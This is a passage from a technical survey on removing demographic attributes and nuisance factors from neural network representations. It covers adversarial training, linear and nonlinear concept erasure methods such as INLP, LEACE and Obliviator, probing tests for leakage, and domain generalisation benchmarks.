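The gender and age labels cover only 436 Twitter users, and a probe may learn patterns that hold only for those users. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) reran the gender and age experiments and then applied the trained probes to other texts. On new Twitter samples, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts, accuracy was between 48.3% and 52.6%, except for age on blogs, where it was 55.1%. Accuracy was just as low for codes from an encoder trained without an adversary. The gender and age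 results therefore don't establish a leak that would affect decisions about new people, and they provide little evidence of how well adversarial training works.

This correction is serious but limited. Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, and they call their results "orthogonal" to the finding that adversarial training does not always remove bias. They tested whether an old probe transfers to new texts. Someone with labelled blogs could train a new probe on the blog codes, and it might find traces that the Twitter probe never learned to use. The race result is stronger evidence because it held up on a large set of unseen tweets, although these came from the same corpus.

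### What stronger adversaries achieve

Elazar and Goldberg tried to close the gap by giving the adversary up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, by changing its weight in the loss, and by training several adversaries at once from different random starting points. The table shows the probe's accuracy with the best setting for each of these changes.

| Adversary | Race (emoji task) | Gender (mention task) | Age (mention task) |
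|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| Larger | 56.2% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| Different weight | 56.8% | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Five adversaries | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

No change worked best for every attribute, and none removed the leak. The figures are somewhat too favorable, because the best setting was chosen using the same tweets that were used to measure it. Training became unstable when the adversary's weight or the number of adversaries was raised too far. With a weight of 5, the emoji classifier never did better than chance, and with ten adversaries the model could not learn the main task. Resetting the adversary at intervals, training it first, adding layers and combining the methods did not help.

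Hiding race was harder when it was correlated with the emojis in the training data. The probe then predicted race with 73.5% accuracy without an adversary and 60.6% with the standard one. Compared with the standard adversary, larger ones raised the probe's accuracy to between 63.8% and 69.4%, while using five adversaries lowered it to 58.6%.

### Why the adversary misses what a probe finds

The encoder changes at every step while the adversary is training. Suppose the code stores the attribute as a single number, +1 for one group and −1 for the other. Once the adversary learns this rule, the encoder swaps the signs, which makes the adversary wrong every time. When the adversary has learned the new rule, the encoder swaps them back. Averaged over training, the adversary is right about half the time, even though the code always determines the attribute exactly. A probe avoids this problem because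 it is trained on an encoder that is no longer changing.

Real encoders change more gradually, but the adversary can still lag behind. Xie and colleagues update all their networks together because others had found this easier to optimise, but they note that alternating the updates gives more control over the balance between encoder and adversary. Moyer and colleagues suggest training the adversary for longer to bring its gradients closer to those of the best possible adversary. This may help, but the head start and the resets in the tweet experiments show that simple versions of this remedy can fail.

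Training an encoder to raise the adversary's loss can also push it towards the wrong goal, because the loss is higher when the adversary is confidently wrong than when it is uncertain. The loss is 1 bit if the adversary gives the true value a probability of 1/2, and 6.6 bits if it gives a probability of 1/100. But reliably wrong answers still reveal the attribute, the problem that Li and colleagues avoided in their hairstyle system. The best possible adversary would never be reliably wrong, so this problem arises only when the adversary lags behind the encoder.

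The adversary's limited capacity matters when an attacker uses a more powerful network. It can't explain the gap between 49.0% and 56.0%, because the probe and the adversary had the same architecture in that comparison.

In text, rare words may add to the problem. Elazar and Goldberg trained ten probes and collected the tweets whose race label at least nine of them predicted correctly. The words in those tweets were rarer in the training data than the words in tweets on which the probes split evenly, so the encoder may have seen them too seldom to learn to hide what they reveal. Rare words are at most part of the explanation, because most of the leak came from the LSTM, which combines the words. The probe reached 67.8% when the researchers combined the LSTM of a leaky encoder with the word vectors of a better-protected one, and 59.3% when they did the reverse.

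These causes matter more in some systems than in others, and some systems are harder to train. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *BLIND*, tried adversarial training on similar text tasks and found it too unstable to be practical.

### A disputed comparison on census records

Moyer and colleagues trained new probes on codes from three methods, using the Adult data set of 45,222 census records. The task was to predict whether a person's income was above $50,000, and the attribute to hide was gender.

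| Codes from | Probe accuracy for gender | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues (adversary) | 88.8% | 83.1% |
| Variational fair autoencoder (statistical distance) | 88.2% | 84.2% |
| Moyer and colleagues (upper bound) | 77.6% | 84.2% |
| Always guessing the majority | 67.5% | 75.2% |

Since the two genders are not equally common here, the codes must hold at least H(s) − H₂(e) bits of information about gender, where H(s) is 0.91 bits. This minimum was 0.40 bits for the adversarially trained codes and 0.14 for Moyer and colleagues' codes, so their direct penalty left less information but did not make the codes independent of gender. The variational fair autoencoder, which uses no adversary, leaked almost as much as the adversarial method, so the failure is not limited to adversarial training.

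Xie and colleagues had reported that a probe did no better on their codes than guessing the majority class. Their probe was linear, whereas Moyer and colleagues used neural networks with up to three hidden layers. A difference in training may also have contributed to the discrepancy. Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier result with what they believed was the same architecture, and their encoder and adversary got stuck in poor solutions. They acknowledge that they may have accidentally built a stronger probe. Their comparison therefore shows only that their own run of a competing method leaked heavily.

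The two teams also report hiding different attributes. Xie and colleagues name age for the Adult data and gender for a German credit data set, while Moyer and colleagues name gender for Adult and age for German. Moyer and colleagues point out that papers that name age for Adult cite an earlier data preparation that specifies gender. Both teams may therefore have used the same labels under different names, but comparing their figures for hidden attributes requires checking the data files. Even then, the German results would settle little, because the data set has only 1,000 records and barely distinguishes the methods.

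### Why linear erasure protects only against linear probes

Another way to avoid an unreliable adversary is to edit the codes of a finished model. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute and then removes the direction w that the classifier uses:

z ← z − (w·z) w / ‖w‖²

It then trains another classifier on what is left, and repeats this until linear classifiers can no longer find the attribute. LEACE, a 2023 method by Belrose and colleagues, needs no repetition because it uses a single formula that gives every group the same average code while changing the codes as little as possible.

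As *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) puts it, LEACE guarantees that no linear predictor does better than the best constant one, provided the loss is convex. The usual log loss is convex, which means that the loss of an average score is never more than the average of the losses. This explains the guarantee:

1. A linear predictor gives each code the score w·z + b.
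2. If every group has the average code m, every group has the average score w·m + b.
3. By convexity, the predictor's average loss in each group is at least the loss of the score w·m + b.
4. A predictor that ignores the code and always outputs w·m + b therefore does at least as well.

This argument doesn't limit nonlinear probes. Suppose the code is a single number, which is −1 or +1 equally often for one group and always 0 for the other. Both groups average 0, so the guarantee holds. But squaring the number identifies the group exactly, so the information is still there. Even a threshold at 0.5 would be right 75% of the time, which the guarantee allows because it covers only convex losses, and accuracy isn't one. Saillenfest and Lemberger note that hiding an attribute from nonlinear probes requires the groups' entire distributions to match, not just their averages.

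The guarantee also applies only to the data used to compute the edit. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) shows that estimation error can leave a difference between the group averages on new data, so a linear probe may beat chance there. When the original signal is strong, the squared size of that difference is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. More examples reduce this error but not nonlinear leakage.

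### Erasure in repeated steps

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, aim to protect finished codes against nonlinear probes. Their method, Obliviator, uses the kernel measure HSIC and repeats two steps:

1. A small encoder learns to lower the HSIC between its output and the unwanted attribute. At the same time, it keeps the HSIC with the original codes high, and with the task labels too if they are available.
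2. A matrix calculation looks for functions of the encoder's output that are strongly related to the original codes and the task, but uncorrelated with every function of the attribute that the kernel allows. The values of these functions become the input for the next encoder.

The second step makes useful information easier for the next encoder to keep. When the researchers trained a single encoder without this step, the probe's accuracy fell, then levelled off above chance, even with four hidden layers.

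They tested Obliviator on BERT codes and compared it with earlier methods, including INLP and an adversarial one. In one set of tests they had adapted BERT to the task and also gave the erasure methods the task labels. In the other, they left BERT unchanged and withheld the labels. For each method they trained ten probes, seven kernel classifiers and three neural networks, and reported the highest accuracy. Chance here means always guessing the more common value. The best earlier method left the following gaps:

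| Data and hidden attribute | Adapted BERT, task labels used | Unchanged BERT, no task labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets, mention task (race) | 12 points above chance | 12 points above chance |
| Tweets, sentiment task (race) | 13 points above chance | 9 points above chance |
| Biographies (gender) | 14 points above chance | 8 points above chance |

Obliviator brought the probes close to chance in all six tests, but the final drop to chance took most of the time. On biographies with unchanged BERT codes and no task labels, reducing the probe's accuracy from 99.4% to 60% took about 159 seconds, and going from 60% to chance took another 324 seconds. With adapted codes, going from 63% to chance took 4,226 of the 4,364 seconds.

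The choice of probe probably affects how well the earlier methods appear to work. Saillenfest and Lemberger applied one of them, KRaM, to the same biographies and used standard neural probes to test whether gender could still be predicted. The probes' accuracy was 56.4%, about 3 points above chance, whereas Akbari and colleagues found accuracy at least 8 points above chance for every earlier method, including KRaM. The two teams ran KRaM separately, so the probes may not explain the whole difference.

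Akbari and colleagues also report a case where probes failed. On codes from their single four-layer encoder, neural probes predicted gender at chance, while a kernel classifier reached about 80% accuracy. After the second step of their method reduced the number of dimensions, the neural probes did about as well as the kernel classifier. That step only computes new numbers from the codes, so it cannot have added information about gender. The neural probes had been unable to learn from the original codes, and a team that used only those probes would have reported complete erasure.

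The same possibility remains for Obliviator's own codes. There is good evidence against it, since deeper neural networks and random forests recovered no more from the codes than the ten standard probes did, but Akbari and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee of optimal erasure. Simai and colleagues prove a guarantee, but only for an ideal solution that their trained codes did not reach.

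### How much removal is enough

Supporters of adversarial training can reply that many uses don't require complete removal. In Xie and colleagues' face experiment, recognition improved even though the codes still contained much information about the lighting. On the mention task, the adversary reduced leakage of race without lowering task accuracy. When the only aim is a better classifier, the remaining information matters only if it changes the classifier's answers.

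The reply is weaker when the aim is privacy, because an attacker can combine small leaks. A probe with about 56% accuracy is nearly useless on one tweet, but a majority vote over 100 tweets by the same person would be right almost nine times in ten if the probe's errors were independent. Errors on one person's tweets are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real figure would probably be lower, but a bound of 0.01 bits per tweet does not keep the author's race private.

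Another reply is that critics ask for proof that no experiment can provide. This is correct, because any finite set of probes can miss information that a different probe would find. A code could even include an encrypted copy of the attribute, which would look like noise to anyone without the key. This limit applies equally to adversaries, direct penalties and Obliviator. It justifies claiming less after a negative result, but not trusting the adversary's score. Although a probe that succeeds on new data proves a leak, failure shows only that this probe, with this much data, did not find one.

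A code that is independent of the attribute can also still reveal it to someone who knows the task label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* gives the example of an attribute and a task label that are independent fair coin flips, and a code that records only whether they match. The code is independent of the attribute, but anyone who has both the code and the task label can work out the attribute exactly. If a two-valued task label is correlated with the attribute, any code that is independent of the attribute but carries information about the task must reveal something about the attribute to a person who knows the task label.

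### A test for a given case

A useful test starts from the use of the codes. If the codes feed one fixed classifier and nobody else sees them, the tester can examine how that classifier's decisions vary with the attribute. If outsiders might obtain the codes, the tester should assume a strong attacker with labelled examples. For that case, the evidence above suggests the following procedure:

1. Freeze the encoder and collect new inputs from people who do not appear in its training data. Divide these people into separate groups for training the probes, choosing among them and testing.
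2. Train several kinds of probe, including linear, neural, kernel and nearest-neighbour classifiers, each with several settings. Repeat this after reducing the number of dimensions.
3. Run the same probes on codes from an encoder trained without any removal. If they find nothing there, they are too weak, or the original codes never contained the attribute in a usable form.
4. Run them again with randomly shuffled attribute labels, as Barrett and colleagues did. Accuracy should then fall to chance.
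5. Train separate probes within each task class, as *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* does, to find leaks that appear only once the task label is known.

Choosing the best probe on data separate from the test data matters because the highest of many scores is biased upwards. If ten independent probes all guessed at random on 10,000 balanced inputs, the highest accuracy would average about 50.8%. Distinguishing a true accuracy of 51% from chance at three standard errors takes about 22,500 test inputs, and more if many come from the same person.

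Accuracy may also be the wrong measure. Saillenfest and Lemberger report description length too, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the attribute labels to someone who has the codes, including the bits used in learning how to read them. A longer description means the attribute is harder to extract. On the biographies, fully trained probes reached 58.8% accuracy on codes from an earlier method, FaRM, and 54.1% on codes from one version of their own method. Yet the description was longer for FaRM, at 237 kilobits against 194, so by this measure the attribute was harder to learn from FaRM's codes. Accuracy would matter most to an attacker with millions of labelled examples, while one with a few hundred would care more about how quickly a probe can learn.

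## Does removing nuisance factors improve results on new data?

People who build classifiers usually care more about errors on new data than about leakage. New data can differ from the training data in several ways. The nuisance factor can take a new value, such as a different scanner at a hospital or an unknown writer's handwriting. Its correlation with the target can change, even if every value is familiar. Familiar values of the nuisance factor and the target can also occur in a new combination, as when a network trained on red sevens and green fours has to classify a green seven.

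Real data often mix these changes. A new hospital may have both new equipment and a higher share of sick patients. The distinction still matters because the argument for removing nuisance factors is strongest when correlations change, but most published tests use new values of those factors.

### Why removal should help

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that searches clinical notes from two hospitals for mentions of drug abuse. One hospital chose its training notes because they were likely to mention it, but later switches to ordinary notes. This changes the link between hospital and label, even though the language of drug abuse stays the same.

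The damage comes through features that reveal the hospital and have nothing to do with drugs, such as a local acronym. What a classifier learns from such a feature has two parts:

P(label | acronym) = Σ P(label | hospital) P(hospital | acronym)

Suppose 80% of the training notes from hospital A and 20% of those from B mention drug abuse, and 95% of notes with the acronym come from A. Judging by the acronym alone, a note that contains it has a 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77% chance of mentioning drug abuse. If the rate at A drops to 10%, the correct figure is 10.5%, but the classifier still uses 77%. A classifier whose code contains no information about the hospital can't make this mistake.

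Tan and colleagues prove a version of this argument. If a classifier would give the same answer had the note come from the other hospital, its error stays constant however the rates at the two hospitals change, provided the label's overall frequency stays the same. They need further assumptions when the text causes the label rather than the reverse. Nobody can observe the same note written at another hospital, so they derive a condition that training can enforce: among notes with the same true label, the classifier's output must be independent of the hospital. This condition is necessary, but it does not guarantee that the classifier would give the same answer if a note came from the other hospital.

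Most of the adversaries described so far instead enforce independence from the hospital over all notes at once. A perfect classifier would flag 80% of the training notes from A and 20% of those from B, so its output is strongly related to the hospital. An ordinary adversary penalises this relationship, but one that also receives the true label does not, because a perfect classifier gives the same output for every note with the same label.

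### Perfect alignment and total error

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) considers the setting of Ganin and Lempitsky, where training uses labelled old data and unlabelled new data. It shows that invariant codes and a small error on the old data do not guarantee a small error on the new data, using a counterexample in which each input is a single number.

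| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs x, evenly spread | from −1 to 0 | from 1 to 2 |
| The label is 1 when | x > −1/2 | x < 3/2 |
| The encoder | adds 1 | subtracts 1 |
| Codes z, evenly spread | from 0 to 1 | from 0 to 1 |
| The label is 1 when | z > 1/2 | z < 1/2 |

Before encoding, a classifier that outputs 1 for every x between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no errors on either data set. After encoding, the two sets of codes have exactly the same distribution, so the code contains no information about which data set an input came from, and no adversary can do better than chance. But each code z now has opposite labels in the two data sets, so any output is right for one and wrong for the other. A classifier's two error rates therefore always add up to 1, and one that makes no errors on the old data gets every new input wrong.

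The result doesn't contradict the guarantee behind Ganin and Lempitsky's method, which limits the error on the new data to the error on the old data plus the divergence plus β, the smallest total error of any one classifier on both data sets. In the example, the encoder reduces the divergence to zero but raises β from 0 for the raw inputs to 1 for the codes, and β is the only term in the bound that nobody can measure without labels for the new data. Zhao and colleagues prove an alternative bound that replaces β with the average disagreement between the two labelling rules. This makes the danger explicit, but the disagreement is just as hard to measure.

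An encoder that maps each new input to 2 − x instead of x − 1 would have succeeded. Its codes also run evenly from 0 to 1, and the label is 1 above 1/2 in both data sets. Both encoders fool the adversary completely and allow perfect accuracy on the old data, so the training loss does not favor the one that works on the new data. This is the same problem as the mirrored viewpoints of Szabó and colleagues, except that it affects labels instead of pictures. The counterexample shows that invariance is insufficient, but it does not show that invariance does harm.

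*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) similarly concluded that where old and new inputs don't overlap, only an assumption about how their labels correspond can justify applying a classifier trained on the old inputs to the new ones. High-dimensional inputs contain a lot of information that identifies the data set but doesn't help predict the label. Removing it makes the two sets of codes more similar, but doesn't remove the need for that assumption.

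### Different label frequencies

For one situation Zhao and colleagues prove that invariance does cause errors. Let ε_old and ε_new be the error rates on the two data sets, and let d stand for the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of difference that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions without overlap. If the labels differ at least as much as the codes do, then

ε_old + ε_new ≥ ½ ( d(labels) − d(codes) )²

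If the codes are perfectly invariant, d(codes) is 0, and the total error is at least half the squared distance between the label frequencies. For example, if half of the old patients and 90% of the new ones are ill, the squared distance is 0.147, so the error rates on the two groups must add up to at least 7.3%.

With two labels, counting errors directly gives a much larger minimum for the total error. If the codes have the same distribution in both data sets, so do the classifier's predictions, and it labels the same share of patients ill in each. If that share is 70%, while the true share is 50% in the old data and 90% in the new, the classifier is wrong for at least 20% of patients in each data set. A different share can move errors from one data set to the other, but the two error rates still add up to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not the tightest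 possible. In their one-dimensional example, the label frequencies are equal, so the bound is 0, but the two error rates add up to 1.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) says that methods combining invariant codes with low error on the old data are "fundamentally flawed" when label frequencies differ in the new data. It proposes matching the codes class by class. Ill patients from both hospitals should then have similar codes, and so should healthy patients, even if the hospitals have different shares of each. Tan and colleagues' condition has the same effect on the classifier's output. Matching by class requires labels, or good guesses at them, for the new data.

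Zhao and colleagues also tested domain-adversarial training, Ganin and Lempitsky's gradient-reversal method, between three collections of digit images with different label frequencies. In all four pairings they plotted, accuracy on the new collection rose steeply within ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the old training data kept improving. The decline fits the bound, but mismatched classes, as in the one-dimensional example, could also cause it, and the curves don't show which did. Someone without labels for the new collection would not have known when to stop training.

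### New cameras, hospitals and sensor positions

Tests with entirely unseen domains are harder still, because training cannot use even unlabelled examples from them. Researchers call this problem domain generalisation. The reference point is plain training, which pools all the training domains and minimises the average error. (Papers call it empirical risk minimisation, or ERM.)

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) found that earlier comparisons had used different networks, data splits and ways of choosing settings. They built DomainBed, a common test with seven image collections, including photographs from different sources, drawings in different styles and wildlife-camera pictures from different sites. They held out one domain at a time and trained on the others, trying 20 random settings for each method. They repeated the whole study three times, training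 45,900 networks in all. Their nine methods included domain-adversarial training and a version that matches codes separately within each class. The table gives average accuracy over the seven collections.

| Settings chosen by accuracy on | Plain training | Adversary | Adversary within classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back images from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.4% | 66.1% |
| One training domain left out in turn | 63.8% | 61.2% | 61.1% |
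| Held-back images from the hidden domain | 68.9% | 68.2% | 68.7% |

Plain training leads in every row, even in the last, where the adversarial methods get help that no real user would have. With settings chosen on the training domains, adversarial training scored 1.3 points higher than plain training on one collection of photographs and 1.2 higher on wildlife cameras, but 2.1 lower on office objects and 2.8 lower on the largest collection. Penalising differences between domains directly also had little effect. CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of the codes, averaged 67.2%.

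Data augmentation had already removed some nuisance factors from the plain classifier, so these figures don't show that removing them is pointless. Except on the digits, every method trained on images with random crops, colour changes and occasional conversion to grey. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe such augmentation as a form of feature removal. Their comparison measures what an adversary adds to a large pretrained network with good augmentation, which in 2020 was nothing on average.

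Results from later benchmarks are slightly more favourable. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on data that combine several input types, such as video and sound. One of their nine methods, JAT, uses gradient reversal on the code of each input type and on the combined code. The table compares JAT with plain training, the best of the nine methods, and a network trained on the new domain itself.

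| Task | Plain | JAT | Best method | Trained on the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, video and sound | 59.8% | 63.0% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions of humans, animals and cartoons, video and sound | 68.9% | 69.8% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults, vibration and sound | 69.9% | 70.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment, video, sound and text | 65.6% | 66.1% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues tested ten combinations of task and input with several training domains. JAT had a higher average accuracy than plain training in all ten, by 0.5 to 4.1 points. Gains this consistent are unlikely to be luck, but they are small outside the kitchen videos, and the best method in each row of the table does not use gradient reversal. On motor faults, JAT closes one point of a thirty-point gap.

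The largest of these comparisons had less favourable results, with none of twelve alternatives to the plain training loss doing significantly better overall. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Napoli and Borin (2026) ran more than 410,000 experiments in which a network recognises walking, running or climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. The new domain was either a data set from other people and devices or a new position on the body, such as the shin instead of the waist. One of the alternatives, FIXED, combines an adversary with blended training examples and a wider margin between classes. Across all the settings tried, it beat plain training in 44.2% of runs and was 1.4 points worse on average. Because FIXED changes three things at once, its result can't be attributed to the adversary alone.

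Changing the network helped more than changing the loss. A component that adapts the network's filters to each input raised accuracy on new data sets by 1.4 points with plain training and by 1.7 with FIXED. Napoli and Borin also found that, for every method, it was hard to choose which version of a network to use. They compared the version that scored best on held-back data from the old domains with the version that would have scored best on the new one. For the most elaborate combinations, choosing by old data captured only 53% of the available gain on new data sets and 26% on new body positions. Some useful encoders may therefore be impossible to identify without data from the new domain.

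Lu, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *HAROOD*, compared 16 methods on similar sensor data, covering new people, positions, data sets and times, and found that none was consistently best. For users unsure what to choose, they suggest CORAL and two methods that align gradients across domains. In Napoli and Borin's experiments, all three did worse on average than plain training, so the recommendation did not carry over to a different set of sensors and networks.

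Two more favourable results come from methods without a domain adversary. Fu, Dong and Meng (2025), in *Disentangling Content from Style to Overcome Shortcut Learning*, give an encoder each image in its original form and in a random artistic style. Training makes the two codes more similar, and their average direction is taken as the content direction. The content part of a code is its projection onto that direction, and the style part is the orthogonal remainder. The main experiments use two content directions. A decoder then learns to rebuild each version from the shared content and that version's style.

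On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, this system recognised objects in an unseen kind of picture with 58.1% accuracy. A similar network that used restyled images only as augmentation reached 52.7%. Removing the loss that pulls the two codes together reduced the full system's accuracy to 51.8%, while removing the step that rebuilds restyled images lowered it by only 1.8 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from making the two versions agree. These figures are far below the 85.7% that plain training reached in DomainBed, mainly because Fu and colleagues trained from scratch, whereas DomainBed started from networks pretrained on a large image collection. One system in their comparison that also used such pretraining reached 71.4%.

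Fu and colleagues also claim to have observed a network learning shortcuts. They pretrained an autoencoder on ordinary photographs and tested its codes on restyled ones. Accuracy on the restyled photographs rose to 13.2% after 1,000 passes through the data and fell to 12.6% after 1,600, while accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed near 70%. They attribute the fall to the network encoding more texture and less general structure. But an autoencoder pretrained on restyled images also lost accuracy on restyled images, from 27.6% to 26.2%, so prolonged training may weaken the codes for reasons largely unrelated to unfamiliar styles.

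The other favourable result comes from *CLEAR*, which tested whether a network can find tumour tissue in slides from hospitals outside the training set, where the stains look different. It measured AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random tumour image above a random healthy one. An ordinary image classifier scored 0.71 and CLEAR scored 0.83. CLEAR also adds a decoder and a loss that groups content codes by diagnosis, so we cannot attribute the 0.12 gain to separation alone. A fairer comparison keeps the decoder and the loss and changes only how the system removes the diagnosis from the style code. In that comparison, an adversary that compares matched and shuffled codes scored 0.79, the CLUB estimator scored 0.76, and CLEAR's own penalty scored 0.83.

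That penalty applies the grouping loss in reverse to the style code, without a second network. Style codes of images with different labels should be at least as similar as those of images with the same label. The loss discourages stain information in the content code only indirectly, by requiring tumours with different stains to have similar content codes.

Sometimes a classifier does better with more information about the domain. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) gives the classifier each picture along with a short description of its style, such as "a pencil sketch". On PACS this beat plain training for most of the pretrained networks tested, though the gain nearly vanished for the largest. When the same visual feature means different things in a photograph and a sketch, the classifier needs information about the style to interpret it, just as Tenenbaum and Freeman's program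 needed information about the accent to recognise the vowel.

### When the correlation changes

A reversed correlation tests the main argument for removal better than new cameras do, because a plain classifier may never have relied on the camera. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) compares methods on data in which a spurious correlation is +90% in one domain, +80% in another and −90% in a third. Removal seems best suited to this kind of reversal, but both adversarial methods failed almost completely in the reversed domain. Domain-adversarial training scored 21.8% and the version that works within classes scored 22.5%, each with an uncertainty of more than a point, compared with 21.1% for plain training.

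The likely reason is that the methods removed the wrong information. Suppose the spurious feature is colour, half of the images in every domain are red, and only the link between colour and label varies. Colour matches the label in 90% of images in one training domain and 80% in the other. A code that stores only colour has the same distribution in both domains, so an adversary cannot use it to identify the domain. A classifier using that code averages 85% accuracy across the two training domains and 10% in a new domain where colour matches the label in 10% of images.

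An adversary that is also given the label can detect the problem, but only barely. Among images with the same label, the share with the matching colour is 90% in one domain and 80% in the other. The colour therefore gives 0.014 bits of information about the domain, a signal that a real adversary could easily miss. DomainBed includes a coloured version of MNIST whose label also depends on the domain. On this dataset, plain training scored 52.0%, the ordinary adversary 51.5% and the adversary within classes 51.9%. The adversary within classes pulled ahead, by 62.0% to 58.5%, only when the settings were chosen with data from the hidden domain. An adversary trained on actual colour labels would have a much easier task, and a fair test of the argument for removal has to supply those labels.

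Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment in *Style or Content?*, changing the training data but not the loss. They trained classifiers to tell which English translation of the Bible a passage comes from. The style of the translation is the target, and the content of the passage is the nuisance factor. If one translation supplies only Genesis and the other only the Psalms, a classifier can succeed by recognising the subject instead of the style.

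The researchers control this shortcut with an overlap α, the share of each translation's passages that also appear in all the others. With k translations of equal size, the information that a passage's content C carries about the style S is

I(C;S) = (1 − α) log₂ k

If two translations have ten passages each and α = 0.4, four passages appear in both and six appear only in each one, which makes 20 texts. For the eight texts from shared passages, both translations are equally likely given the passage, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains. For the other twelve, the passage identifies the translation, so no uncertainty remains. The average uncertainty is 8/20 = 0.4 bits. Identifying the translation takes 1 bit, so content provides 0.6 bits, which matches the formula.

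Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa at six levels of overlap and tested each classifier at all six. These are some of the accuracies for two translations:

| Overlap in training | Tested at α = 0 | Tested at α = 0.4 | Tested at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.9% | 63.8% | 55.3% |
| 0.2 | 88.5% | 81.5% | 65.4% |
| 0.4 | 84.2% | 91.5% | 75.5% |
| 1 | 87.4% | 88.6% | 86.7% |

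The classifier trained without overlap scores highest while the correlation between content and style from the training data holds, but barely beats chance once content no longer predicts style. The classifier trained with full overlap scores between 85.9% and 88.6% at every level tested. Both were trained on the same number of texts, so the one with full overlap saw half as many different passages.

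To test whether the classifiers retained content, Liu and colleagues froze each one and trained a linear probe to match codes of the same passage in two translations. The probe found the right match more than 70% of the time when the classifier had been trained without overlap, and less than 10% of the time when it had been trained with full overlap. Even without an adversary, training gradually discarded content once it stopped helping with the task, or at least made it unavailable to a linear probe.

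The table shows that, by ignoring content, the classifier trained with full overlap loses 7.5 points when the old correlation holds and gains 31.4 when content is uninformative. If every future data set were one of these two extremes, relying on content would give better results on average only if the correlation held in more than about 81% of them. That figure applies to two Bible translations and one language model, but anyone can make the same calculation for another task.

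Tan and colleagues' toolkit repeats this kind of test with clinical notes, hate speech and other texts. It resamples the data so that the label is, for instance, four times as common in one source as in the other during training and a quarter as common at test time. They compared 19 methods, including both kinds of domain adversary, which here receive the factor correlated with the label. They concluded that breaking the correlation in the training data, by sampling each source so that the label is equally common, remains a strong baseline. But resampling discards or repeats examples, and it's impossible if some combination of source and label never occurs.

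### New combinations of familiar factors

When some combinations of content and style are missing from the training data, the two are correlated. Suppose there are six equally common colours and each digit appears in only k of them, all equally often. Digit and colour then share log₂(6/k) bits of information. That is 0.26 bits with five colours per digit, 1.58 with two, and 2.58 with one, which is the full entropy of the colour. This is the competing equilibrium that Xie and colleagues describe, and removing style conflicts most with accuracy when the most combinations are missing.

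*CLEAR* trained models on k randomly chosen styles of each class and tested them on the same class in the remaining styles. The datasets were MNIST digits in different colours or with effects such as stripes, the pictures in PACS, and celebrity faces with different hair colours. CLEAR and its variants generally did better than two older methods that merge the codes of images from the same class. They also improved on an ordinary image classifier, by a margin that varied across the ten random splits. As training covered more styles per class, the ordinary classifier improved and the advantage of separate codes levelled off.

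The calculation above is also a problem for CLEAR's penalty. With two colours per digit, a style code that records the colour exactly holds 1.58 bits about the digit, which the penalty discourages. CLEAR assumes that style and label would be unrelated in a large unbiased sample, but the loss is computed on the biased one. The gains show that training can succeed despite this conflict, but it is unclear how much of them comes from the penalty, because the loss that groups content codes by label could be enough to make the network group a striped seven with a plain one.

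### Telling help from harm

Removing a nuisance factor should help when the plain classifier relies on it, the correlation that makes it useful will change in the new data, and the training data contain enough combinations of factor and content to tell the two apart. The adversary must also receive the factor itself, rather than a domain label that only loosely tracks it. Xie and colleagues' gain under new lighting partly fits these conditions, since every person appeared in every lighting condition.

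Removing a factor should hurt results when its correlation with the label will persist in new data, as a link between age and disease usually does, or when label frequencies differ and the adversary ignores the labels. It should also hurt when later layers need the factor to interpret the content. If the plain classifier never used the factor, removal should change little, which is probably the case in much of DomainBed.

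These cases can look alike on a single test set. An experiment that distinguishes them would vary the correlation and hold everything else fixed:

1. Train the same network with plain training, with an adversary that receives the true nuisance labels, and with resampled data in which the nuisance factor and the target are uncorrelated.
2. Add a control in which the adversary receives randomly shuffled nuisance labels. It disturbs training in a similar way but has nothing to remove.
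3. Choose all settings on data held back from the training domains.
4. Test every version on several sets with the same label frequencies, in which the correlation runs from its training value through zero to its reverse. Use separate sets for new values of the factor and for combinations missing from training.

The adversary's accuracy relative to plain training then points to the cause.

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
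|---|---|
| Lower at the old correlation, higher at zero and in reverse | The plain classifier relied on the nuisance factor, and removal helps |
| Lower at every correlation | Training removed content along with the nuisance factor |
| The same at every correlation | The plain classifier did not use the factor, or the adversary failed to remove it |
| Higher everywhere, and equally so for the control | The disturbance helps by itself, and removal adds nothing |

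A probe on the frozen codes distinguishes between the two explanations in the third row. If resampling helps as much as the adversary does, it is the better choice because it doesn't require a second network or tuning the adversary's weight.

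## Removing speaker identity from speech

A recording of speech contains emotion and the echo of the room as well as the words and the speaker's voice. Anger changes pitch and pace, which also differ from person to person, so a system that evens them out to hide the speaker may also remove signs of anger.

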